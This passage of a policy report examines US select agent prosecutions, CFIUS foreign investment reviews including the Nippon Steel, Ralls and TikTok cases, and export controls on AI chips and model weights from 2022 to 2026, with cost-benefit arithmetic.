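Steven Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, New York, used harmless bacteria in exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, emergency workers noticed laboratory equipment in the house and the police called the FBI. Investigators considered bioterrorism charges, but none of the bacteria were select agents. Prosecutors instead accused Kurtz and Robert Ferrell, a geneticist in Pittsburgh, of mail and wire fraud, because Ferrell had ordered about $256 worth of bacteria and given them to Kurtz. Ferrell pleaded guilty to a minor offence in 2007. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008.

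Neither man was convicted of breaking the select agent rules, so their cases mainly show how prosecutors used other laws once an investigation had begun. A researcher who reads about Butler might reasonably hesitate to report a missing vial, although the rules depend on such reports.

In February 2017 William Gibbs went to a hospital in Georgia and said he had been exposed to ricin, a select agent. Prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered select agent. In September 2018 Judge Richard Story dismissed the charge in *United States v. Gibbs* because the criminal law, read literally, no longer covered ricin.

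The mistake came from a change in section numbers. In December 2004 Congress amended the law to refer to agents listed in sections 73.4 and 73.5 of the HHS regulations. Three months later, to match the Agriculture Department's numbering, CDC moved its main list, which includes ricin, from section 73.4 to 73.3. Section 73.4 now contained only the agents that both departments regulated, and section 73.5 contained exemptions. CDC had noticed that the criminal law relied on its list and added a note to redirect readers, but the note corrected a reference that Congress had already replaced.

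The government asked the court to overlook an obvious error, but Judge Story left it to Congress to correct. Judges generally refuse to extend a criminal law beyond its text, even when they can guess what the legislature meant. On his reading, the error had also left unregistered possession of Ebola virus and plague bacteria outside the statute since 2005. Congress corrected the error in July 2019. Other laws still prohibited biological weapons throughout this period, so the error mostly affected cases in which prosecutors could not prove a harmful purpose.

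### Congress and laboratory accidents

The Bioterrorism Act requires HHS to review and republish its list at least every two years, which gives CDC a fixed schedule for reconsidering old decisions. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep Restricted Data under continuous review, but it set no deadlines. CDC has often missed the two-year deadline. It finished one review in January 2017 and the next in December 2024, almost eight years later. The Bioterrorism Act does not remove an agent from the list if a review is late, so the existing controls stay in place during a delay.

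Congress has been most attentive to the program after accidents. At Texas A&M University in 2006, a researcher without approval to work with select agents caught brucellosis from a contaminated chamber in an approved laboratory. The university did not report the infection promptly. CDC suspended the university's select agent research in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. In October 2007, a House subcommittee held a hearing on the rapid growth in high-security laboratories.

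The same subcommittee returned to the subject in July 2014, after CDC had sent some of its less secure laboratories anthrax bacteria that might still have been alive. About 80 staff may have been exposed, though none fell ill. Another hearing followed in July 2015 on the Defense Department's anthrax shipments. These hearings put pressure on the agencies. The 2017 rules on inactivating pathogens addressed the failure to kill the bacteria reliably, but Congress did not rewrite the Bioterrorism Act.

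The accident at CDC also exposed a conflict of interest, because the agency runs some of the laboratories it regulates. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) concluded in 2017 that the select agent program was not fully independent of the laboratories it oversaw. APHIS inspectors can visit CDC's laboratories and CDC inspectors can visit those of APHIS, but each agency still depends on the other's cooperation.

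The select agent rules do not cover laboratory equipment, and in 2026 GAO found a related weakness in how federal agencies sell it. *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to 'severe bioterrorism threat'*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, reports that HHS and the Department of Agriculture sold 1,316 pieces of used laboratory equipment between 2022 and 2025 without assessing whether buyers could use it to make biological weapons. Nine were freeze dryers and mass spectrometers that appear on the Commerce Department's export control list. GAO investigators using false identities acquired four pieces that experts considered a security risk. The agencies generally agreed with GAO's recommendation to assess such risks before future sales.

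## Foreign investment reviews by CFIUS

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national-security risk, and the President can block a deal the committee refers to him. Its powers come from Section 721 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. CFIUS judges each deal separately and considers who would own the company behind a technology, whereas the select agent rules control who may hold a pathogen. The Treasury Department chairs the committee, and eight other departments and White House offices are permanent members, including Defense, State, Commerce and Justice.

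### How the committee gained its powers

President Ford created CFIUS by executive order in 1975. Oil-exporting countries had grown rich as oil prices rose over the previous two years, and members of Congress feared they would buy strategic American companies. The committee could study such investments but not stop them, and it met only ten times in its first five years.

In 1986 the Japanese company Fujitsu tried to buy Fairchild Semiconductor, a California chip maker that supplied the military. Officials at the Commerce and Defense Departments objected, and Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987. Fairchild already belonged to a French-controlled company, so the objections probably had as much to do with Japanese competition as with foreign ownership. The dispute also showed that the President had no clear way to stop a purchase without declaring a national emergency. Congress responded in 1988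 with the Exon-Florio amendment, which added Section 721 and let the President suspend or prohibit foreign takeovers.

The next reform followed a deal that CFIUS had cleared without a full investigation. In early 2006 Dubai Ports World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, bought a British firm that ran terminals at six American ports. Most members of Congress learned of the purchase from the news. A House committee voted 62 to 2 to block the deal, and the company agreed to sell the American terminals. The Foreign Investment and National Security Act of 2007 established CFIUS in statute, made investigations the norm for buyers controlled by foreign governments, and required more reports to Congress.

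By 2017 the main worry was China. Chinese investors were buying small stakes in American technology start-ups, which could give them access to technical secrets without giving them the control that brought a deal under Section 721. The House voted 400 to 2 for a bill to close this gap, and a version of it became the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA) of 2018. The committee can now review certain purchases of land near military bases and other sensitive sites. It can also review a minority investment in a business that deals in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gets a board seat, access to private technical information or a say in important decisions. Members of Congress debated singling out particular countries, but the regulations do not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFIUS* (2020). The regulations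 exempt some investors from Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom from the new rules on minority stakes.

### One deal, step by step

Filing with CFIUS is voluntary for most deals, but mandatory for some investments in critical technology and some in which a foreign government has a large interest. Suppose a company from Singapore agrees to buy a Californian firm whose sensors go into factories and Air Force planes. If exporting the sensors to Singapore would require a licence, the companies would probably have to file at least 30 days before closing.

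Many companies report deals to CFIUS even when they are not required to, because a cleared deal gets a "safe harbor", which means the government cannot reopen it unless the companies misled the committee or broke an agreement with it. An unreported deal stays open to review indefinitely. Companies can submit either a declaration of about five pages, which the committee must answer within 30 days, or a full notice, which takes longer and costs up to $300,000 in fees.

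| Stage of a full notice | Time limit | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 45 days | Clearance or an investigation |
| Investigation | 45 days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances | Clearance, conditions, withdrawal or referral to the President |
| Presidential decision | 15 days | Permission, suspension or prohibition |

The whole process can therefore take 120 days. In practice it can take much longer, because companies that run out of time often withdraw their notice and refile it, which restarts the review.

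If the committee finds a risk that it can manage, it negotiates a mitigation agreement. The Singaporean buyer might promise to keep the sensor factory in the United States, store its designs on a separate network and let only approved staff see them. It might also have to appoint a government-approved security officer at the company and pay for outside audits. At least one federal agency then monitors the agreement, often for years. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, the German-controlled phone company, for breaking its agreement by failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorised access to sensitive data.

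If no conditions would be enough to protect national security, the committee tells the companies, which usually abandon the deal. If they don't, it can refer the case to the President, who must announce the decision publicly. To prohibit a deal, the President has to find "credible evidence" that the foreign buyer "might take action that threatens to impair" national security, and must also find that other laws offer too little protection. The first finding is easy to make because it requires evidence of a possible threat, not proof that the buyer plans harm.

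### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Congress has never defined "national security" in Section 721. Senator James Exon's original bill also covered threats to "essential commerce", which the Reagan administration opposed because officials could have used the phrase to protect American companies from competition. Congress removed the phrase but asked officials to read "national security" broadly. The Treasury left the term undefined in its first regulations, reasoning that a definition might narrow the President's discretion.

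When the Treasury rewrote the regulations after FIRRMA, a commenter again pointed out that "national security" was undefined. In *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020), the Treasury pointed to the factors that Congress had listed and left the term undefined. The factors include defence production, critical infrastructure and American technological leadership, and end with anything else the President or the committee considers appropriate. In FIRRMA, Congress advised the committee to ignore questions of national interest unconnected to security. Leaving the term undefined lets officials respond to dangers that nobody foresaw in 1988, such as a foreign owner's access to millions of people's health records, but it also makes decisions hard to predict and leaves room for economic or political motives.

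The regulations are more specific about method. Before the committee imposes conditions or refers a deal to the President, it must assess three things:

- threat: the foreign buyer's intent and ability to harm national security
- vulnerability: how far the nature of the American business exposes the country to such harm
- consequence: what could reasonably happen if the buyer exploited the vulnerability.

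The purchase of Jupiter Systems shows how threat, vulnerability and consequence fit together. Jupiter makes equipment that displays many video feeds at once, and its customers include the US military. The Chinese company Suirui bought it in 2020 without telling CFIUS, which asked for a filing in 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) reports that officials found a listed Chinese military company indirectly held an interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. That connection bears on the threat, while Jupiter's place inside military and infrastructure systems created the vulnerability. The possible consequence was that someone could compromise those systems. President Trump prohibited the purchase in July 2025.

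Threat and vulnerability roughly correspond to the probability of harm in a break-even calculation, and consequence corresponds to the size of the loss. But the regulations do not require numbers for any of the three, and the method leaves out what the country would lose by refusing the investment.

### The caseload in 2025

In its latest annual report, published in August 2026, CFIUS counted 207 notices and 140 declarations for 2025, a total of 347 filings. It cleared 67% of these filings in the first review or assessment period. Of the notices, 114 went to an investigation. Companies withdrew 61 notices and refiled 51 of them. Each refiling counts as a new notice, so there were fewer separate deals than filings.

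| Year | Notices | Investigations | Withdrawn notices | Presidential decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 79 | 27 | 1 |
| 2018 | 229 | 158 | 66 | 1 |
| 2020 | 187 | 88 | 29 | 1 |
| 2022 | 286 | 163 | 88 | 0 |
| 2024 | 209 | 116 | 49 | 2 |
| 2025 | 207 | 114 | 61 | 2 |

Presidents made only nine decisions on the 2,263 notices filed between 2016 and 2025, but the committee affected more deals without a presidential decision. In 2025 companies abandoned seven deals because the committee found no adequate safeguards or proposed conditions that they would not accept. The committee imposed conditions in connection with 25 notices that year, about 12%, and 15 of those deals went ahead under a mitigation agreement. The law firm Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026) notes that this share held steady for a second year while abandonments over security increased.

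At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Agencies made 40 related site visits during the year. Staff also searched for unreported deals. They identified thousands of possible cases, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested nine filings. Investors from China accounted for the most notices, 33, but many were refilings. Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most separate deals.

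### Regulations without a cost estimate

The Treasury wrote the FIRRMA regulations without the full economic analysis that an ordinary rule of this size needs. In its 2019 proposal, it stated that Executive Order 12866 did not apply because the rules related to a foreign affairs function. In the final rule, it added that an April 2018 agreement between the Treasury and the White House budget office had already exempted CFIUS regulations from the usual central review. OIRA, the office that conducts that review, therefore did not examine the costs and benefits.

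The Defense Production Act also exempts these regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's rulemaking procedure. It instead has a simpler procedure, which requires at least 30 days for public comment and written answers to the comments. The Treasury followed this procedure and changed several definitions as a result, so the public had more influence than over some other national-security rules.

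The Treasury argued that the law on small businesses did not apply either, but it voluntarily studied the rule's effect on them. It started with 832 American businesses in which foreign investors had acquired a stake of at least 10% in 2018. Of these investments, 576 were worth less than $50 million, which the Treasury used as a rough sign that the business was small. It rounded that number up to 600, compared it with the country's 30.2 million small businesses, and certified that the rule would not significantly affect a substantial number of them.

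This comparison is not very informative because most small businesses, such as restaurants and repair shops, never seek foreign capital. Of the businesses in the Treasury's data that did receive foreign investment, 69% were classified as small. The data also left out stakes below 10%, although FIRRMA extended the reviews to many of them. The Treasury acknowledged that its figure missed some affected firms and included others that the rule would not affect. It asked for comments on the effect on small firms and received none.

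The only cost that the proposal measured was paperwork, in hours:

200 notices × 130 hours = 26,000 hours a year  
550 declarations × 20 hours = 11,000 hours a year

The 37,000 hours would cost $18.5 million a year at an assumed $500 an hour for lawyers and executives. The actual cost is probably lower, since companies filed only 140 declarations in 2025. Yet OIRA classified the final rule as "major" under the Congressional Review Act. A major rule usually has an effect of at least $100 million a year, although serious harm to investment or competition can also qualify. The rulemaking statement contains no dollar estimate to explain the classification.

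*U.S. National Security and De-globalization* (Godsell, Lel and Miller, 2023) uses the 2007 reform to estimate the wider effect of CFIUS reviews on investment. It compares foreign takeovers in industries that the reform exposed to closer scrutiny with those in other industries, before and after the change, and finds that takeovers declined in the exposed industries. The comparison removes trends that affected all industries equally, but it is less reliable if the financial crisis, which began soon after the reform, hit the two groups differently.

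Changes in total investment are hard to attribute to CFIUS reviews alone. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated that Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from about $46 billion in 2016 to $29 billion in 2017 and $5 billion in 2018. Tougher reviews stopped some deals, including a $1.2 billion bid for the payments company MoneyGram. But the Chinese government had also restricted investment abroad from late 2016, and most of the decline came before FIRRMA became law in August 2018. These totals also don't measure how much security the country gained.

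### The price of one decision: Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

An analysis of the regulations would measure the effect of having a review system, but not the economic effect of blocking a particular deal. Section 721 does not require the committee to consider that second effect. Officials assess the danger to national security and may disregard losses to shareholders, workers or customers.

Blocking a foreign acquisition can impose large losses on the target company and its shareholders. In December 2023 the Japanese company Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, about 40% above the previous closing price. The premium made up roughly $4 billion of the $14.1 billion bid. If the purchase risked a security loss of $100 billion, blocking it would have had to reduce the probability of that loss by at least four percentage points to justify giving up the premium. The shareholders might have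 reduced their loss by finding another buyer, but U.S. Steel would also have lost the investment that Nippon Steel had promised.

The danger in this case was unusual because Japan is a close American ally and nobody suggested that U.S. Steel held important military secrets. The concern was that Nippon Steel might one day cut steel production in the United States, leaving the country short of steel for defence and infrastructure. The steelworkers' union opposed the deal in an election year, and Pennsylvania, where U.S. Steel has its headquarters, was a decisive state. In March 2024, while the review was under way, President Biden said the company should remain American-owned. Donald Trump promised to block the sale.

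The committee could not reach agreement and sent the case to the President in December 2024. Biden prohibited the purchase on 3 January 2025. The companies sued, claiming that he had made up his mind in advance for political reasons and that the review had been a sham. In April, before any court had ruled, President Trump ordered a new review. On 13 June he allowed the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement, and the sale closed five days later.

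The agreement included a "golden share", which gives the government a veto over some of the company's decisions. Without the government's consent, U.S. Steel may not move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production abroad or reduce a promised investment of about $11 billion by 2028. In September 2025 the company reversed a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois, after officials reportedly warned that they would use the veto.

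Two Presidents reached opposite decisions on the same buyer and company within six months. The golden share partly explains this, because it addressed the fear of lower production more directly than Nippon Steel's earlier promises. But the terms also protect jobs at particular plants, which is closer to industrial policy than to guarding against spying or sabotage, the aim of most mitigation agreements. Outsiders cannot easily tell which considerations decided the case, because there is no definition of national security and no published comparison of costs and benefits.

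### What courts can review

Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's decision to prohibit a deal or the findings behind it. A buyer therefore cannot argue in court that the evidence was weak or that a milder condition would have been enough. Since 2018, companies have had to bring any challenge to the committee's own actions directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

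In March 2012 Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon near restricted Navy airspace. It notified CFIUS only after the purchase closed. CFIUS ordered construction to stop, and in September President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects. Ralls sued, arguing that the government had violated its right to due process by not showing it the evidence. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, a trial judge held that the ban on judicial review of the president's decision did not cover this claim. The judge still dismissed it, finding that Ralls had no protected property interest and had received enough process even if it did.

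On appeal, the D.C. Circuit disagreed in July 2014 in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). Ralls owned the projects under state law, so the government could not take them without due process. Before the president prohibits a deal, officials must tell the buyer what they intend to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. They need not disclose classified evidence. The law firm Hunton called the unanimous decision "sweeping", but its direct effect may be smaller. *CFIUS Review Requires Due Process* (2014), by the law firm Debevoise, observes that most companies notify the committee before closing, when their property rights still depend on the outcome. Ralls never got to build the wind farms. It settled with the government in 2015 and sold the projects.

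In the Jupiter case, the government sued, and the company, Suirui, invoked the same right in its defence. The committee had extended Suirui's deadline to sell twice, finally to 3 February 2026, according to the complaint that the Department of Justice (2026) filed six days later. The lawsuit was the first in which the government asked a court to enforce an order under Section 721. Suirui replied that the committee had given it only a summary of the evidence. The government argued that the trial court could not consider this defence.

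On 26 May the court rejected the government's argument about its jurisdiction, but ruled that the committee's letters had given Suirui enough information to respond. It put Jupiter under an independent receiver while the lawsuit continues. The law firm Freshfields notes that the court deferred to the President's finding of a threat. Companies can therefore raise constitutional objections even when the government sues them, but the courts have so far protected only the right to a fair procedure and have not questioned the President's judgement.

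### TikTok

In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought Musical.ly, a video app popular with American teenagers, without notifying the committee. It later merged the app into TikTok. The committee opened a review in 2019, and in August 2020 President Trump issued two orders. The first banned dealings with TikTok under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the second required ByteDance, under Section 721, to sell its American business within 90 days.

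Federal judges soon blocked the ban, largely because the emergency powers law bars the President from restricting the exchange of informational material such as films and photographs. Section 721 has no such exception. ByteDance challenged the sale order in the D.C. Circuit, but the court paused the case in early 2021 so that the new administration could negotiate.

The negotiations lasted until 2022 and produced a draft mitigation agreement of about 90 pages. ByteDance offered to store Americans' data with the US company Oracle, let outsiders inspect its software and give the government the power to shut TikTok down. Officials concluded that they could not verify compliance. The software had about two billion lines of code, and they estimated that Oracle would need three years to review it, by which time ByteDance would have changed much of it.

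Congress ended the stalemate in April 2024 with a law that banned American app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok after 19 January 2025 unless ByteDance sold it. The law named TikTok and ByteDance, and gave the President a procedure for adding other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Unlike a presidential finding under Section 721, the law was open to full constitutional review.

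In *TikTok v. Garland*, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the law affected free speech but treated it as content-neutral, so they applied a less demanding test. They found that the government had an important interest in keeping China from collecting data on 170 million American users. They did not rely on the classified evidence or on the government's other argument, that China might manipulate what users saw.

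After the ruling, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the deadline several times. In January 2026, more than five years after the order under Section 721, ByteDance transferred control of the American business to a joint venture with mostly American investors, keeping just under 20%. The committee had found a risk that it could not resolve through an agreement or even a presidential order.

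### Reports to Congress and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Each time Congress expanded the power to block deals, it also wanted more information about how officials used that power. Senior officials must certify to Congress the results of completed reviews and investigations. CFIUS's annual report covers filings, delays, withdrawals, conditions and compliance. Congress learns from the classified version when the committee has recommended a prohibition, and members can ask for a briefing.

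Secrecy limits what the public learns from these reports. The committee must keep companies' information confidential, including the fact that they filed. The law also requires an assessment of whether foreign countries are following a coordinated strategy to buy American makers of critical technology, but for 2025 the committee said it could not give a meaningful unclassified summary of that assessment. Readers can learn from the public report how many deals the committee handled and how fast, but they cannot tell whether it stopped the right ones.

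Recent changes have tried to speed up reviews for friendly investors without relaxing them for China. In February 2025 President Trump's America First Investment Policy called for a fast track for investors from allied countries. It also called for mitigation agreements based on concrete steps that companies can finish, rather than permanent obligations. The golden share in U.S. Steel does not fit that aim well. Later that year the Treasury launched a fast-track pilot in which frequent investors supply information before they have a deal to report, and on 6 February 2026 the committee asked for public comments on it (Gibson Dunn, 2026). According to *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026), the fast track is expected to start in 2027. A separate Treasury programme covers American investment abroad.

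Congress keeps adding to the committee's work. A 2024 law brought the Agriculture Secretary into reviews of farmland and food businesses, and the current Congress has amended the provisions on property near government facilities. But lapses in government funding between October 2025 and April 2026 paused the deadlines for pending cases for more than 120 days in total, as long as a full review is supposed to take.

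## Export rules for AI chips and model weights, 2022 to 2026

The recent controls on AI chips are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the same regulations that covered encryption in the 1990s. Since 2018, the legal basis for the EAR has been the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which lets the Commerce Department list sensitive items and require a licence to export them, send them between foreign countries, or transfer them within one. The Act sets general goals and leaves the choice of technologies to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under the Act, BIS should restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential, and should also preserve American leadership in science and manufacturing. Officials have cited these goals both to tighten the controls on AI chips and to loosen them.

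### The chip rules from October 2022

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips, and making them depends on a few suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Chips are therefore easier to control than encryption software.

BIS first acted through private letters, telling Nvidia and AMD in August 2022 that they needed licences to sell their best AI chips to China. A general rule followed on 7 October. According to GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, the rule required licences to send China advanced chips, certain chip-making equipment and other items for use in supercomputers. BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", which an applicant could overcome only with strong evidence. The rule also covered some chips made abroad with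 American technology and required Americans to get a licence to support certain advanced chip production in China.

BIS argued that China could use the chips to modernise its military, improve calculations for nuclear and other weapons, and monitor its citizens. A month earlier, the White House had announced the broader aim of keeping as large a lead as possible for the United States in certain key technologies. It had previously tried to keep the country a couple of generations ahead.

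BIS told GAO that it issued the 2022 and 2023 chip rules as interim final rules partly to avoid stockpiling. If it had first published a proposal, Chinese companies could have bought the chips while the public was commenting. This is a good reason for speed, and BIS later revised the controls in response to comments. The White House budget office reviewed the rules before publication and sent them to six other departments.

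Nvidia soon designed slower versions of its chips that stayed within the 2022 limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the technical test for controlled chips and extended the controls to more countries, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. It also required licences to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices were. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls again, and BIS began to restrict the fast memory that AI chips need.

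The main measure in these rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. For Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023:

990 trillion operations a second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

The strictest controls start at 4,800 TPP, so the H100 is more than three times over the line.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

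The chip rules had been aimed at China and a limited group of other countries. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the licence requirement to the whole world through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS reasoned that chips sold anywhere could be diverted to China, and cited reports that Chinese companies had bought them through foreign subsidiaries. The same rule eased the requirement for most buyers.

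| Destination | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|
| 18 partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Generally no licence needed if buyers certified that they would follow certain conditions |
| China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo | Presumption of denial, as before |
| All other countries | Small orders exempt, larger orders allowed up to a national limit, and more for approved data centres |

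The national limit for 2025 to 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double it by giving the US government security assurances. India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland were among the countries with limits, which helps explain why friendly governments objected.

The rule also created the first general export control on model weights. BIS gave two reasons for treating weights as the most sensitive part of a model. Someone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with weapons or cyberattacks, and a thief can copy them anywhere in the world at once. The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations whose developers had not published the weights. A developer with H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about 30,000 of them for three months:

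30,000 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 8 million seconds ≈ 10²⁶ operations

Companies from the partner countries could receive such weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS would by default refuse licences to companies from other countries. The control also covered foreign models trained on American-designed chips. However, BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a customer in India could still send questions to a model whose weights stayed in the United States.

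BIS left open-weight models, whose weights are published, out of the control. It judged that the economic and social benefits of publishing the weights "currently outweigh the risks". Small companies could build products on such models, and independent researchers could study their safety. BIS also believed that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and it knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is the rule's clearest comparison of benefits and risks, but BIS did not quantify either. It said that the government would keep watching for greater risks.

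BIS saw no point in controlling closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, because anyone could obtain the open one. The control would therefore have covered fewer models each time a developer anywhere released a stronger open model. On 20 January 2025, five days after the rule was published, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as a leading OpenAI model on several mathematics and programming tests. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter for each unit of training text, DeepSeek had trained the underlying model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 3% of the threshold. BIS had called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures, but R1 showed how quickly a fixed threshold could become misleading.

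### What BIS counted

In issuing the Diffusion Rule, BIS relied on ECRA's exemption from the APA's rulemaking procedure, but it gave companies four months to comply and invited comments during that time. The delay also gave buyers time to stockpile, so preventing stockpiling cannot have been the main reason for skipping a proposed rule.

The rule was "significant" under Executive Order 12866 and therefore subject to OIRA review, but the section gives no dollar estimate of its costs or benefits. It also has no analysis of the effect on small businesses, because the law requires one only for rules that must go through notice and comment. The only new figure is for paperwork. BIS expected 800 more submissions, and the longest of the average times it listed for any type of submission was an hour and a half:

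800 submissions × 1.5 hours = 1,200 hours at most

That would be less than one full-time employee works in a year, for a rule that limited sales of the most valuable chips to most of the world. The estimate excludes lost sales, the cost of securing data centres, and any business that foreign customers might give to Chinese suppliers. It also excludes the benefit of keeping chips and weights from hostile governments.

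The other costs can be much larger, as company accounts show. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to fit the 2023 limits. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory it could no longer sell and supplies it had agreed to buy. If the country lost the same amount and the control was meant to prevent a military loss of $1 trillion, the control had to reduce the probability of that loss by 0.45 percentage points to break even. BIS could have published a calculation like this without revealing any intelligence.

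### From non-enforcement to new sales to China

On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. BIS called the rule burdensome and said it had damaged relations with countries in the second group. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, also points to protests from industry and foreign partners. But BIS left the rule's text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

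This informal approach caused confusion about which older controls still applied. Since 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule seems to have merged this requirement into its worldwide licence requirement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then stopped enforcing. Quartz (2026) described reports that Chinese AI companies may have obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule and that exporters still needed these licences. That reading is reasonable, but BIS published it a year after the announcement that caused the confusion.

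Meanwhile, the administration had made it easier to sell chips to China directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. An exporter must show that American customers will not face delays, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and sell no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States. The bureau said the change was needed to maintain American technological superiority, a reason it had also given for the earlier restrictions.

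BIS expected the January rule to add even less paperwork than the Diffusion Rule, with 100 more licence applications a year and 28.3 more hours of work. The total should be about 50 hours at the 29.7 minutes per application that BIS lists in the same section. BIS again gave no dollar estimate of costs or benefits, although the rule was "significant" and could affect billions of dollars of sales.

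BIS also exempted the January rule from Executive Order 14192, the ten-for-one order, because its main direct benefit was improved national security. OIRA's 2025 guidance requires agencies to support that exemption with a benefit-cost analysis. The rule doesn't include one, though the government may have done one without publishing it. The exemption is also awkward because the rule relaxed a control that officials had introduced for national security.

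### Remote access and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from a data centre in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR, and it repeated that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer received results, but no chip, software or controlled technology crossed a border.

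*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It controls chips according to their use rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre's owner or operator also needs a licence if the centre starts serving such customers on this scale after receiving the chips. BIS decides each application on its merits.

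The threshold is 12 million TPP, counted across data centres that are linked to work as one. Converted into H100s, it is far below the main limits in the Diffusion Rule:

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre threshold, 2026 | 12 million | 760 |
| Diffusion Rule: licence-free purchases by one buyer in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Diffusion Rule: national limit for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |

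The new threshold is a little over a third of the 2,048 chips of similar speed that DeepSeek reported using to train the model behind R1. A Chinese company might still avoid the control by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected operators. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what online shops and social media show their users, because BIS does not consider them an equal security threat.

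The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States and their subsidiaries are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor. The exemption does not cover the data-centre control, so the American company would still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

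BIS argues that companies with access to this much computing power could train and run models that help develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and that support cyber-espionage, targeted disruption of computer systems, theft of algorithms and disinformation. BIS named similar dangers in the Diffusion Rule. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), takes the wording of its title from Executive Order 14434, which replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official documents. The announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, although BIS runs the EAR.

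The rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the EAR's entry for model weights. The EAR therefore no longer contain a general control on frontier model weights, although a licence order in June 2026 had covered two of Anthropic's models. BIS kept one useful provision, which extends its control over foreign-made chips to shipments anywhere in the world.

BIS again issued an interim final rule and is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February to get a licence, so some will have to apply before BIS has responded to the comments. Morrison Foerster suggests companies consider commenting on the threshold and on the method for adding up linked data centres.

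### The proposal to make developers report

In September 2024 BIS proposed a less restrictive rule for frontier models. Companies would have to report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They would describe how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. The proposal followed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers under the Defense Production Act, the law that also contains CFIUS's powers. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

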